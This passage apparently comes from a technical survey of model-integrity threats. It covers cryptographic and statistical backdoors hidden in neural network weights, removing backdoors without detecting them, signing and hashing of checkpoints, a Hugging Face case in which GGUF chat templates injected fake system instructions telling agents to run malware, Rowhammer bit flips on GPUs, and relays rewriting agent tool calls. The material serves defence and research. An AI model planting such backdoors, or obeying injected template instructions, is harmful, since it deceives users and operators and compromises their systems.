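The signature method works on any model. A secret password would be just as hard to find by querying, but anyone who read the weights could copy it. With signatures, the weights contain only the public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one, so even a tester who finds the backdoor in the weights cannot use it.

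Someone who can inspect the weights may well find the backdoor, though. The construction adds a signature-checking circuit beside the original network without disguising it, so the guarantee of undetectability holds only for black-box access. A backdoor in a language model can have the same limitation. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work that built cryptographic functions into a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. No efficient tester could trigger that backdoor, even with the weights, but the construction did not make it fully undetectable to someone who had them.

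Fine-tuning often fails to remove the signature backdoor. Ordinary inputs never contain a valid signature, so the checking circuit always gives the same answer and nothing in training pushes it to change. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can protect any network from gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. The trainer runs three copies of the network and takes a majority vote. Changing one weight can alter only one vote, which cannot change the majority, so the gradient is zero and the weights never move. Three identical copies would be obvious to anyone who opened the file, but not to a customer who used the model as supplied.

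### A secret direction in random weights

To deceive a tester who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues chose a model in which most of the weights are supposed to be random. A random Fourier features network has one hidden layer. Each unit in it has a list of weights gᵢ, drawn from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and a random shift bᵢ. Training leaves both alone and sets only the output weights wᵢ. The classifier is

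h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))).

The malicious trainer chooses a secret list of numbers k, most of them zero, and draws each gᵢ from a distribution that looks Gaussian, except that gᵢ·k is almost always very close to a whole number plus a half. The weights therefore fall into evenly spaced layers along the direction k, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds k to the input. The angle inside each cosine then moves by about 2π times a whole number plus a half, which is an odd multiple of π. Since

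cos(a + π) = −cos(a),

every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer. The network contains no password, checking circuit or special rule for an auditor to find.

Telling Gaussian pancakes from an ordinary Gaussian is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem. Earlier work showed that an efficient solution would also solve certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and base encryption on them.

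For the rest of the proof, suppose someone has an efficient detector for the backdoor. They could take a set of vectors of unknown origin, use them as the hidden weights, train the output weights as usual and run the detector on the finished network. The result would reveal whether the vectors were pancakes or ordinary Gaussians, which would solve the lattice problem.

This argument works only if the distribution of honest weights is known. In a random Fourier features network, the honest hidden weights are Gaussian by definition, so the attacker knows what to imitate. Most neural networks start from random weights too, but training changes them in ways nobody can describe with a formula. Further training might also destroy the secret pattern, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive it.

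The trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so a customer could receive a backdoored model even with a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The customer could close this gap by supplying the random numbers or requiring proof that the trainer drew them properly. Such proofs take the trainer considerably more work than the training itself. They are also hard to use when the customer is paying for expertise as well as computing power, because there is no agreed algorithm to check.

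Anyone who sees an input before and after the backdoor is activated can subtract one from the other to get k. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that people without the key can efficiently find stronger ways to manipulate the classifier than the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner little that others can't get.

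### What happened when researchers built one

The 2022 paper contained no experiments. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) implemented its white-box construction in Python in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their main test used inputs of 64 numbers, 1,200 hidden units and a key with 10 non-zero entries. The backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one.

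Adding the key changed the answer for 86.9% of inputs. After the researchers made the pancakes thinner, so that the products gᵢ·k lay closer to a half, the key changed at least 99.8%. A random key changed about 49%. Collins and colleagues treat this as the chance level, so the higher rates show that the backdoor responds to its own key. But if attempts were independent, an outsider trying random keys would need only about two to change a given answer, which fits the criticism from Bogdanov and colleagues.

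Six statistical checks, three on the weights and three on the model's behaviour, found no significant difference between backdoored and clean models. To rule out that the tests were too weak, Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models and again found no difference. But this comparison measures false alarms, and a test too weak to detect anything would also pass it. A better check would be to apply the tests to a model with a known flaw of similar size.

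The experiment shows that the mechanism works and that building it takes only ordinary programming skill, but not that these particular models are undetectable. The hardness assumption concerns what happens as the problem grows, and the largest inputs tested had 128 numbers. Collins and colleagues state that their results are no evidence that such sizes are secure. They also note that an operator who kept the inputs might notice the same shift recurring in otherwise unrelated cases, even if the model itself looked clean.

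### Obfuscated networks and language models

A trainer can hide a backdoor in far more kinds of network by obfuscating every model before releasing it. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) consider a company that trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. They prove that the company can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor, assuming that this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Outsiders who see activated inputs can't make new ones, whereas they can with the random Fourier features backdoor.

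Goldwasser and colleagues warned that obfuscation's guarantees were too weak to hide a backdoor in a naturally trained model. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by obfuscating the honest model too. Their result therefore matters only where customers already accept obfuscated models, because an obfuscated model would stand out immediately among ordinary checkpoints. The obfuscation is also so inefficient that Bogdanov and colleagues consider the constructions far from practical.

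An attacker can't hide a key in the last digits of a language model's input, because the input is text. Kalavasis and colleagues instead use steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, and assume that a suitable method exists. Their work is purely theoretical.

### Sparse secrets in trained image classifiers

Most people who download a model get weights that training has already shaped, so there is no known random distribution for an attacker to imitate. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, create one by adding noise. They start with a trained image classifier and change some of the weights in its final, fully connected layers. For each group of weights w that feeds one selected neuron, they compare

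clean reference: w + η
backdoored: w + η + ξs.

Here η is Gaussian noise, ξ is a random number and s is a secret direction whose entries are mostly zero. A small change to the image shifts the model's internal signal along s, and the altered layers carry that shift forward until the model outputs the attacker's class.

A defender who knows w can subtract it, but still has to decide whether the remainder is pure noise or noise that varies slightly more in one unknown direction. This is the detection version of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Researchers believe this problem is computationally hard when the direction is sparse enough and the extra variation small enough. Goldwasser and colleagues had used the same problem to hide a backdoor in a random network with one hidden layer.

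Choudhary and colleagues prove that no efficient detector keeps a constant advantage as the layers grow wider. This guarantee is weaker than the 2022 one because the advantage tends to zero but need not be negligible, and the theorem doesn't establish how quickly it shrinks. The proof also assumes that the noise leaves the classifier's answers unchanged on nearly all inputs.

The researchers tested three architectures on three image datasets. The attack succeeded on 60.8% to 99.6% of altered images, depending on the architecture and dataset. Three existing detectors had an average gap of 0.12 between their true-positive and false-positive rates. With ten random seeds for each combination of architecture and dataset, chance could produce a gap of about that size. However, these detectors weren't designed for this attack.

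Measuring accuracy, a simpler test, might have done better. Adding noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the backdoored ResNet-18 models lost an average of 8.5 points on one dataset and 9.1 on another. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could probably have identified many of them. Because measuring accuracy is an efficient test, this suggests that the guarantee did not hold at the sizes tested, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns very wide layers. The vision transformers lost less than 1.5 points on every dataset, so this test would have been much less useful against them.

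### Two inputs that look the same to the model

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be undetectable even to a detector with unlimited computing power. The result covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed table A of Gaussian random numbers that compresses n input values into a smaller number m. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that inputs far apart after the first layer cannot end up close together.

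The attacker picks a random list z of +1s and −1s, then draws A so that Az is extremely close to zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the model gives almost the same output for x and x + z. The earlier backdoors change the answer for a nearly identical input, whereas this one makes the model treat two different inputs as nearly identical. An attacker could use such a collision to create a false match or slip something past a screening system.

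The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't depend on assuming that any problem is hard to solve. An honest random table usually contains directions like z too, but finding one is as hard as solving the lattice problems used in cryptography. The attacker already knows z because they chose it first.

The distance is small but not negligible, and Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that nearly reaches the limit this distance sets on detection. The test sums the squares of the numbers in A. The total averages mn for a table without a backdoor and about m less for a backdoored one, which has almost no variation along z. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, √(m/n) is 0.1. One such model would be hard to judge, but the test could expose a supplier that released on the order of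 a hundred, each with its own backdoor.

The experiments were basic. In one, the researchers trained a network on pictures of clothing and used the backdoor to alter an image of an ankle boot. The network placed the altered image much closer to the original than it placed another picture of a boot.

### What the proofs compare

Each proof compares a backdoored model with the output of a particular honest process, and these processes differ a great deal.

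| Source | Honest model | Assumption | Testers covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any model | One-way functions exist | Efficient testers who can only query |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer of Gaussian weights | Lattice problems are hard | Efficient testers with the weights |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, after obfuscation | Obfuscation and one-way functions exist | Efficient testers with the weights |
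| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifier with added noise | Sparse PCA is hard | Efficient testers with the weights, for very wide layers |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep network with a fixed Gaussian first layer | None for undetectability | All testers, apart from a small advantage |

The white-box proofs don't cover large language models trained in the usual way and released without obfuscation, so they don't show that a Lazarus edit or a backdoor learned from poisoned text is undetectable. But if their assumptions hold, no scanner can work on every kind of model, so passing a scan can't prove that an untrusted supplier's model is clean.

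All these attackers need nearly the highest level of access. They must control the training, or at least the random numbers it uses, or be able to change the weights before release. The method of Choudhary and colleagues only requires uploading an altered copy of a public model.

Detection depends heavily on whether the defender has a trusted copy of the original model. Choudhary and colleagues let the defender know the original weights, but they compare the backdoored model with a clean version that also has added noise. A repository that rejected every unexplained difference from the original, for example by comparing checksums, would reject both versions. Checking against the original reveals less about a fine-tuned or compressed model, which legitimately differs from it in many places. The bank in the first example has no trusted copy, because the malicious company trained the only model.

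### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that, for some tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one, even if the backdoor is undetectable.

They build on a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the results. The u cancels out. Each attempt uses P three times, so it fails at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs P gets wrong.

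The same idea works for a model if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe answer for an input x*, the defender chooses two random points on a straight line with x*, queries the model at those points and extends the line through the two answers to x*. They repeat this several times and take the median. The attacker may have corrupted the answer at x*, but each random point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input, and corrupting the answers to most ordinary inputs would make the model visibly inaccurate.

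The defender doesn't need the weights or any new labelled data, but the model has to be very accurate. In high dimensions the random points usually lie far from x*, so extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an error of at most δ with n input values, the model must be within δ/(20n) of the true answer on most inputs. With 100 input values and a permitted error of 0.1, this margin is 0.00005. A refined version loses somewhat less accuracy if the noise in the true answers is random and not malicious.

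Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give a similar method for polynomials, whose loss grows quickly with the polynomial's degree. They also treat "Fourier-heavy" functions of ±1 inputs. These are sums of products of inputs in which every product that appears has a substantial coefficient. Shallow decision trees are an example. The defender uses the supplied model only to identify which products matter, then estimates their coefficients from fresh, trusted data. An attacker can't hide an important product without making the model inaccurate, so the new model is essentially independent of the attacker's choices.

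These guarantees depend on three conditions:

- The supplied model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest random sample.
- The defender must know how ordinary inputs are distributed. The main theorems assume that they are uniform.
- The correct answers must be close to a linear, polynomial or Fourier-heavy function. The defender usually has to assume this, and the attacker must not control it.

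The last condition is the main obstacle for language models, because nobody has shown that the right continuation of a piece of text is close to any of these functions. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

Randomised smoothing, a more familiar defence, runs the model on many copies of an input, each with a little random noise added, and averages the outputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that smoothing can neutralise a backdoor if the change that activates it is much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. The attacker can also corrupt the model's outputs for all inputs close to a chosen one, so that the noisy copies get wrong outputs too. The 2024 method avoids this problem by running the model on points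 spread across the whole range of ordinary inputs.

Ordinary fine-tuning is easier to apply but has no such guarantee. Choudhary and colleagues retrained their backdoored classifiers on 1% of the training data. In one combination the attack's success rate fell from 60.8% to 21.9%, but in two others it stayed at 99% or higher.

There may be no general method for removing backdoors. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender must decide whether a given input is that trigger. If the defender has unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning the function from examples. If the defender's computing power is limited, defence is easier than learning for some classes of function, but impossible for classes rich enough to contain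 obfuscated programs. Neural networks can imitate any logic circuit, so a defender who knows only that the model is a large network probably can't be sure of removing every backdoor.

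## Replaced model files and flipped memory bits

A defender who can't find or remove a backdoor may still be able to check whether anyone has changed the model since an honest developer released it. This requires a trusted record of the original, but no knowledge of the attack. The check works very well for detecting an altered or replaced model file, but it can miss changes an attacker makes to the weights after they are loaded into memory.

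### How a hash exposes a changed file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits, called a hash or checksum. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, in a pattern that nobody can predict. An attacker who wants a malicious checkpoint to have the honest one's hash has no practical method better than trying altered files, and each try succeeds with probability

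2⁻²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷⁷.

Comparing hashes therefore has a true-positive rate of practically 100% for any change, however small, and a false-positive rate of zero for an unchanged file. The best detector for Lazarus edits did worse on both measures. But a mismatch doesn't show whether the change is harmful, because a faulty download causes one just as a backdoor does.

The operator also has to get the reference hash from somewhere the attacker can't change. If a website displays the hash beside the file, an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. Digital signatures deal with this problem. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing, which works roughly like this:

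1. The developer computes a hash of every file in the model's directory.
2. The developer signs the list of hashes with a private key.
3. The user downloads the files and the signed list, and checks the signature with the developer's public key.
4. The user hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list.

An intruder who changes both the file and the list still can't sign the new list without the private key.

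Developers can also sign without keeping a permanent key. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes how Sigstore, a free signing system, issues a short-lived key tied to the signer's online identity and records the signature in a public log. Attackers have no long-lived key to steal, and developers can search the log for signatures they didn't make. *Sentry* (2025) uses Sigstore's format to sign training datasets as well as models.

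A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but a provenance record is needed to show how the signer made it. In SLSA, a widely used framework for provenance, this record identifies who or what built the file, the instructions and settings used, and the hashes of the ingredients. For a fine-tuned model, the ingredients would include the base checkpoint and the training data.

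NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery* reports that checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step. Operators may skip it, partly because hashing large models is slow. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some checkpoints exceed a terabyte and that hashing time on an ordinary processor grows in proportion to size. It proposes moving the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs the model.

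### When a malicious model passes the check

A model can be malicious before anyone signs it. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned data, the resulting model still has a valid signature, and every copy matches its hash. A complete provenance record would help investigators find the poisoned dataset later, but it wouldn't warn the user.

An attacker can also compromise the signer. Someone who steals the private key, or takes over the account that Sigstore uses to identify the developer, can put a valid signature on a malicious checkpoint. A public log helps only if the developer reads it. Requiring signatures from two people makes the attack harder because the attacker must compromise both.

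An insider may be able to change the reference hash. Suppose an employee replaces the checkpoint, updates the hash in the company's database and deletes the log entries for both changes. The malicious file will match the stored hash at the next check, so the true-positive rate falls from practically 100% to zero. To prevent this, a company can keep the reference hash and the logs on a separate system that the people who manage the weights can't edit.

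Legitimate changes are a more common problem. Fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it changes the hash, so the original developer's signature no longer applies. Whoever made the change has to sign the new version, and users have to trust that person too. Most people who run models on their own computers use quantized versions, which store each weight at lower precision to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls the resulting problem a "verifiability gap". Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision and maliciously once quantized. A signature on the full-precision file doesn't protect against such a model if the signer didn't test the quantized version.

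### Obvious damage and careful edits

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, treat direct changes to a frontier model's weights as a lower priority than poisoned training data because they are easier to detect. One of their examples is pruning, in which an attacker sets many weights to zero, and anyone who inspects the file can see the zeros. Another example is adding random noise to the weights, which makes the model's predictions suddenly worse. Developers routinely save checkpoints during training and record how well each one predicts held-out text, so the drop would stand out.

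They are more worried about swaps, in which an attacker trains a malicious model separately and substitutes it for the real one. A well-made substitute would have no suspicious zeros and could perform normally. They propose signing each checkpoint, verifying its provenance at every stage of development, and regularly checking the model being served against a reference hash. If an operator checks weekly, a swap can go undetected for at most a week, provided the reference hash is intact.

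The obvious traces in Banerjee and Aarne's examples of direct changes come from crude damage. RAND's security guide warns that direct changes can be hard to detect, but it includes changes meant to add hidden functions, which explains the apparent contradiction. An edit designed to preserve ordinary behaviour, such as Lazarus, would hardly affect the recorded test results.

Banerjee and Aarne write about companies that train frontier models and can compare them with their own saved checkpoints, while RAND's guide covers AI systems of all kinds, including those built on models from public repositories. Users of these models often can't verify where they came from and may have no trusted original to compare them with.

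Both sources are therefore right about their own cases, and RAND's complaint about weak provenance supports the same remedy. But Banerjee and Aarne's argument for giving direct changes a low priority is weaker, because it relies on crude attacks that a capable attacker has little reason to choose, except for sabotage.

Hashes also work poorly during training, because every step changes the weights and there is no fixed reference. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the weights, the data and the random numbers at each step, so that an auditor could repeat the calculation. They admit this would take an enormous amount of storage. If each checkpoint were one terabyte and training lasted 100,000 steps, the saved weights alone would fill 100,000 terabytes. Saving fewer checkpoints takes less storage, but an attacker could then tamper with the weights between two of them, and the next checkpoint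 would include the change.

### Who can reach the weights

RAND (2024) also studied in detail how attackers could steal a frontier model's weights. It lists 38 methods in nine categories, including software flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, physical break-ins and bribed employees. Some are cheap. One USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180. The study excludes tampering, but many of these methods would also help an attacker change the weights.

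The study defines five security levels, each designed to stop more capable attackers than the one before. The last column of the table shows which measures would also help against tampering.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures relevant to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who used them |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Logs of all sensitive actions; control over where copies are kept |
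| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Approval by several people; frequent comparison of systems with a trusted configuration |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware protection for the logs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except in production |

SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. A company worried about an employee replacing a checkpoint therefore needs at least SL3. Defending against an attacker who can also erase the evidence probably requires the protected logs of SL4. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

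Some defences against theft do little against tampering. RAND recommends limiting how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights, because a thief has to copy out terabytes. An attacker planting a backdoor sends data into the system instead, and may need to write only a tiny fraction of that amount.

Even good controls may not stop senior staff. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives can often override security rules and give a plausible business reason for unusual access. They recommend that several people approve each deployment and that someone independent check that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint.

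### Malicious model files on Hugging Face

In November 2026, attackers distributed malicious model files without changing the weights. Düzgün (2026) first reported the attack in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, published by the security project Malspark on 27 November. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

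The title overstates what is known about the victims. Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of people affected could be lower. Downloading or loading the files did no harm unless the user ran a command that the model displayed or gave an AI agent permission to run commands.

All five models were in GGUF, a format popular for running models at home. A GGUF file contains a description of the model, its weights and a chat template. The template is a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads, and it can add text that never appears in the chat window.

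Three of the models came from one account and targeted agents. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. This was a prompt injection delivered inside a model file, and it did not require altered weights because the model was only responding to the text it was given.

The other account uploaded two models with a Windows trojan placed after the weights, in a part of the file that software for running GGUF models never reads. A malicious template instructed the model to start every answer with a command that would extract the trojan and run it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), which is based on Düzgün's report, the trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

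ThreatRoundup reports that this account created its repositories on 22 November and uploaded the two models with clean templates, then added the malicious instructions on 26 November. The two models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and anyone who downloaded them before the change received the trojan without the instructions for running it. A user who had recorded the original file's hash would have noticed the change, but the original already contained the trojan.

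A scan of the weights would have missed both attacks. Düzgün's tool checks the templates and looks for extra data after the weights, and it can rebuild a clean file with the weights unchanged. Antivirus programs did not flag the live files, according to ThreatRoundup, and compression hid one copy of the trojan from scanners that search for known file patterns. Safetensors, another common format, doesn't allow hidden data after the weights, because its loader rejects any file that the weights don't fill exactly. A Safetensors model can still come with a malicious template in a separate file.

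Signing could prevent a similar attack on someone else's model, but only if the signature covers the whole package and is checked. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers often sign the weights but not the templates and settings, which people expect to edit. Signing would not have helped here, because the attackers published the models under their own accounts and could have signed them too.

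The scan found about one malicious repository in 650,000. The share of malicious models on Hugging Face could be higher, because the scan looked for bad templates and extra data and couldn't detect backdoors in the weights.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found on 29 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but one of the files was still available from Ollama, another model download service, where it had 173 downloads. A hash can identify a known malicious file as reliably as a known good one, and KIberblick recognised this file without downloading it because its SHA-256 hash matched the one in Düzgün's report.

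HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an earlier case, even less like an attack on weights, in which a copy of an OpenAI release came with a script for installing password-stealing software. Its download count reached about 244,000 within 18 hours in May, but The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that someone inflated the count to make the repository look trustworthy.

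### Changing the weights in memory

Before a model can run, the computer copies its weights from the file into memory. If the weights change in memory, the file on disk still matches its hash and has a valid signature.

Memory chips store bits as tiny electric charges arranged in rows. The charges leak, so the chip restores them many times a second. Reading one row over and over makes the charges in nearby rows leak faster, so a bit may flip before the chip restores its charge. Attackers can cause such flips deliberately with a technique called Rowhammer. Kiribuchi and colleagues list it among eleven major types of attack on AI systems and note that MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of such attacks, has no entry for it.

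With Rowhammer, an attacker may not need permission to write to the model's file or even to its memory. The operating system and the GPU normally stop one customer's program from touching another's data. But the attacker only reads rows that their own program is allowed to read, and the electrical disturbance from those reads reaches the victim's adjacent row. Renting time on the same GPU can be enough. On the access ladder, this attacker looks like an ordinary cloud customer, who can run their own code on the machine, unlike a chatbot user.

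*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first such attack on an NVIDIA GPU. The card was an A6000, a workstation model also available in the cloud, and its error-correcting memory was switched off. The attacker and victim took turns using the card, and their data stayed in its memory between turns.

The attacker first tested their own memory for bits that flipped easily. The researchers found eight in the four memory banks they tested. The attacker then released a block of memory containing one of these bits, and the memory manager gave it to the victim's program, which stored part of its model there. The attacker repeatedly read the neighbouring rows until the bit flipped. Flipping a bit took at least about 12,300 reads of a row between two refreshes.

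The researchers tested the attack on five image classifiers, including ResNet50. They made 50 attempts with each flip, moving the model in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the worst result. One flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%. Averaged over the five models, accuracy fell from 71.26% to less than 0.1%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. Two other flips lowered the average by 0.02 percentage points.

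### Why one bit can matter so much

The difference lies in which part of the number the flip hits. The models stored each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign s, five for the exponent e and ten for the fraction f. The value of an ordinary weight is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024).

Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to e, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and can overwhelm the network's other calculations. Changing the lowest fraction bit alters the same weight by less than 0.1%. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026), which uses bit flips to make language models generate text endlessly, notes that a flip's effect also depends on the bit's position in 32-bit numbers and 8-bit integers.

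The attacker in GPUHammer did not need to choose a particular weight. With a flip in the highest exponent bit, eight attempts were enough, on average, to cut accuracy by more than 99% of its original value. That would take about five minutes at the researchers' pace of 50 attempts in half an hour. They found no such flip for models with 32-bit weights, although they might have found one by testing more memory.

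Large language models have many more weights, but a single flipped bit can still severely damage them. *TFL* (2026) cites earlier work that showed this in models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) chose single bits by studying open-weight language models, then flipped the same bits in vision-language models built on them. Accuracy fell by at least half in the configurations tested. An attacker could therefore use a public model to choose which bit to flip, then attack a different product that contains that model.

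Random flips are much less effective. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) randomly flipped about three in every 10,000 weight bits of OPT-125M, a small language model, in each of 500 trials. The model failed badly in 26 trials (5.2%) and stayed close to normal in most of the others. It stored its weights as 8-bit integers, which have no exponent, so one flip can't multiply a weight by 65,536.

### Error-correcting memory and a later attack

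Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair small errors. On these workstation cards, every 16 bytes of data appear to have one extra byte, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three or more flips in the same 16 bytes can look like a single error, and the hardware then "corrects" the wrong bit and reports nothing unusual.

GPUHammer caused only isolated bit flips, so error correction would have stopped it. Error correction takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed the machine-learning programs the researchers tested by 3% to 10%. They considered this a reasonable tradeoff, but systems with these cards leave error correction off by default.

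A year later, the same group showed that error correction is not a complete defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) read the rows next to the target far more often than before, bypassed the chip's own protection against Rowhammer, and caused many more bit flips.

| | GPUHammer | GPUThor |
|---|---|---|
| Cards with flips | A6000 | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 |
| Flips per gigabyte, error correction off | 16 | 72,768 to 377,552 |
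| Error correction on | Not tested | About one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000 |
| Effect demonstrated | Image classifiers stop working | GPU crashes; attacker gains full control of the machine |
| Tested hardware without flips | A100, RTX 3080 | Cards with HBM or GDDR6X memory, and newer GDDR6 cards |

With error correction on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, and one that it silently miscorrected. Each uncorrectable error stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card. Lin and colleagues estimate that repeated crashes could make a cloud machine unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day.

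In this study, the researchers altered the tables that the GPU uses to find data in memory, which gave an ordinary user administrator rights over the whole machine. They did not measure the effect on a model's accuracy. With error correction on, the attack took less than two minutes after four days of preparation. The researchers assumed that the attacker had exclusive use of the GPU. The attack worked through the one silent error even with a standard protection for the computer's main memory switched on, but the more common errors, which caused crashes, required that protection to be off.

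An attacker with administrator rights could then replace the checkpoint, change its reference hash or delete logs stored on that machine. An attacker who starts with very little access can therefore gain the high level of access needed to tamper with a model file.

These results apply mainly to workstation cards. The server chips that run many large models use a different kind of memory called HBM, and neither study produced flips in the HBM it tested. This may be partly because error correction inside the chip hides single flips. Cloud companies can also block these attacks between customers by giving each customer separate memory banks or a whole GPU.

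### Noticing a flipped bit

The damage GPUHammer caused is easy to notice. An operator could test a classifier with ten images whose correct labels are known and raise an alarm if it gets all ten wrong. A clean ResNet50 would set off the alarm about once in ten million tests, while the damaged one would set it off more than 99% of the time. The cause is harder to find because the file on disk is intact. Reloading the model restores the correct weights until the attacker flips the bit again.

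More selective attacks would be harder to notice. *TFL* describes earlier research in which fewer than 25 flips made language models ignore their safety training. Another attack made models give wrong answers in fluent, natural language. But an attacker who needs to flip 25 particular bits has to place each one on a memory cell that flips easily, and GPUHammer found only eight such cells in four banks. GPUThor produced many more flips, which may make selective attacks more practical, but it didn't test this.

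To detect flipped bits directly, an operator would have to hash the weights in the GPU's memory, not just the model file. Banerjee and Aarne's method of regularly comparing the weights' hash with a reference hash would work if it hashed the copy in memory, but a change made between checks would go undetected until the next one.

Error-correcting memory can provide an earlier warning, because the card counts the errors it fixes and a sudden rise may indicate an attack. Lin and colleagues found that this counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Ordinary users can also read it, so attackers can use it to check whether their attack is working.

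## Responses altered on the way to the user

Even if a model's file and memory are intact, somebody can change its response before the user receives it. Many developers connect their coding agents to models through an API router, or relay, a service that forwards requests to several model providers. A relay offers one key for many models and can switch providers when one fails. It may also charge less, or serve regions where a provider doesn't sell directly. Coin Insider reports that one relay, OpenRouter, claims more than 5 million users and handles 70 trillion tokens a month.

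### From the model to the agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, and the agent uses a relay.

1. The agent encrypts the request and sends it to the relay.
2. The relay decrypts the request, checks the customer's key, chooses a provider account and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection.
3. The provider's model writes a response. Part of it is prose for the developer, and part is a tool call, a structured instruction such as a command to run.
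4. The relay decrypts the response, counts the tokens for billing, encrypts the response again and sends it on.
5. The agent runs the command.

The relay can read everything at steps 2 and 4, including any passwords in the developer's files that the agent sends to the model. At step 4 it can also replace the command, and the agent can't detect the replacement if the new command has a valid format.

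Both connections use TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. TLS prevents outsiders from reading or changing data between two endpoints, but the relay is an endpoint of both connections, so it can read and change the data without breaking any encryption. The agent can check the relay's certificate, but this confirms only that it has reached the right relay. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* that customers let the relay read their messages so that it can route them, which also gives it the power to rewrite them.

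Relays also buy access from one another. Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) describes a chain of four services in which the customer chooses only the first, but each can read and change everything. One malicious relay can alter a command without the others noticing, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

### What 428 routers did

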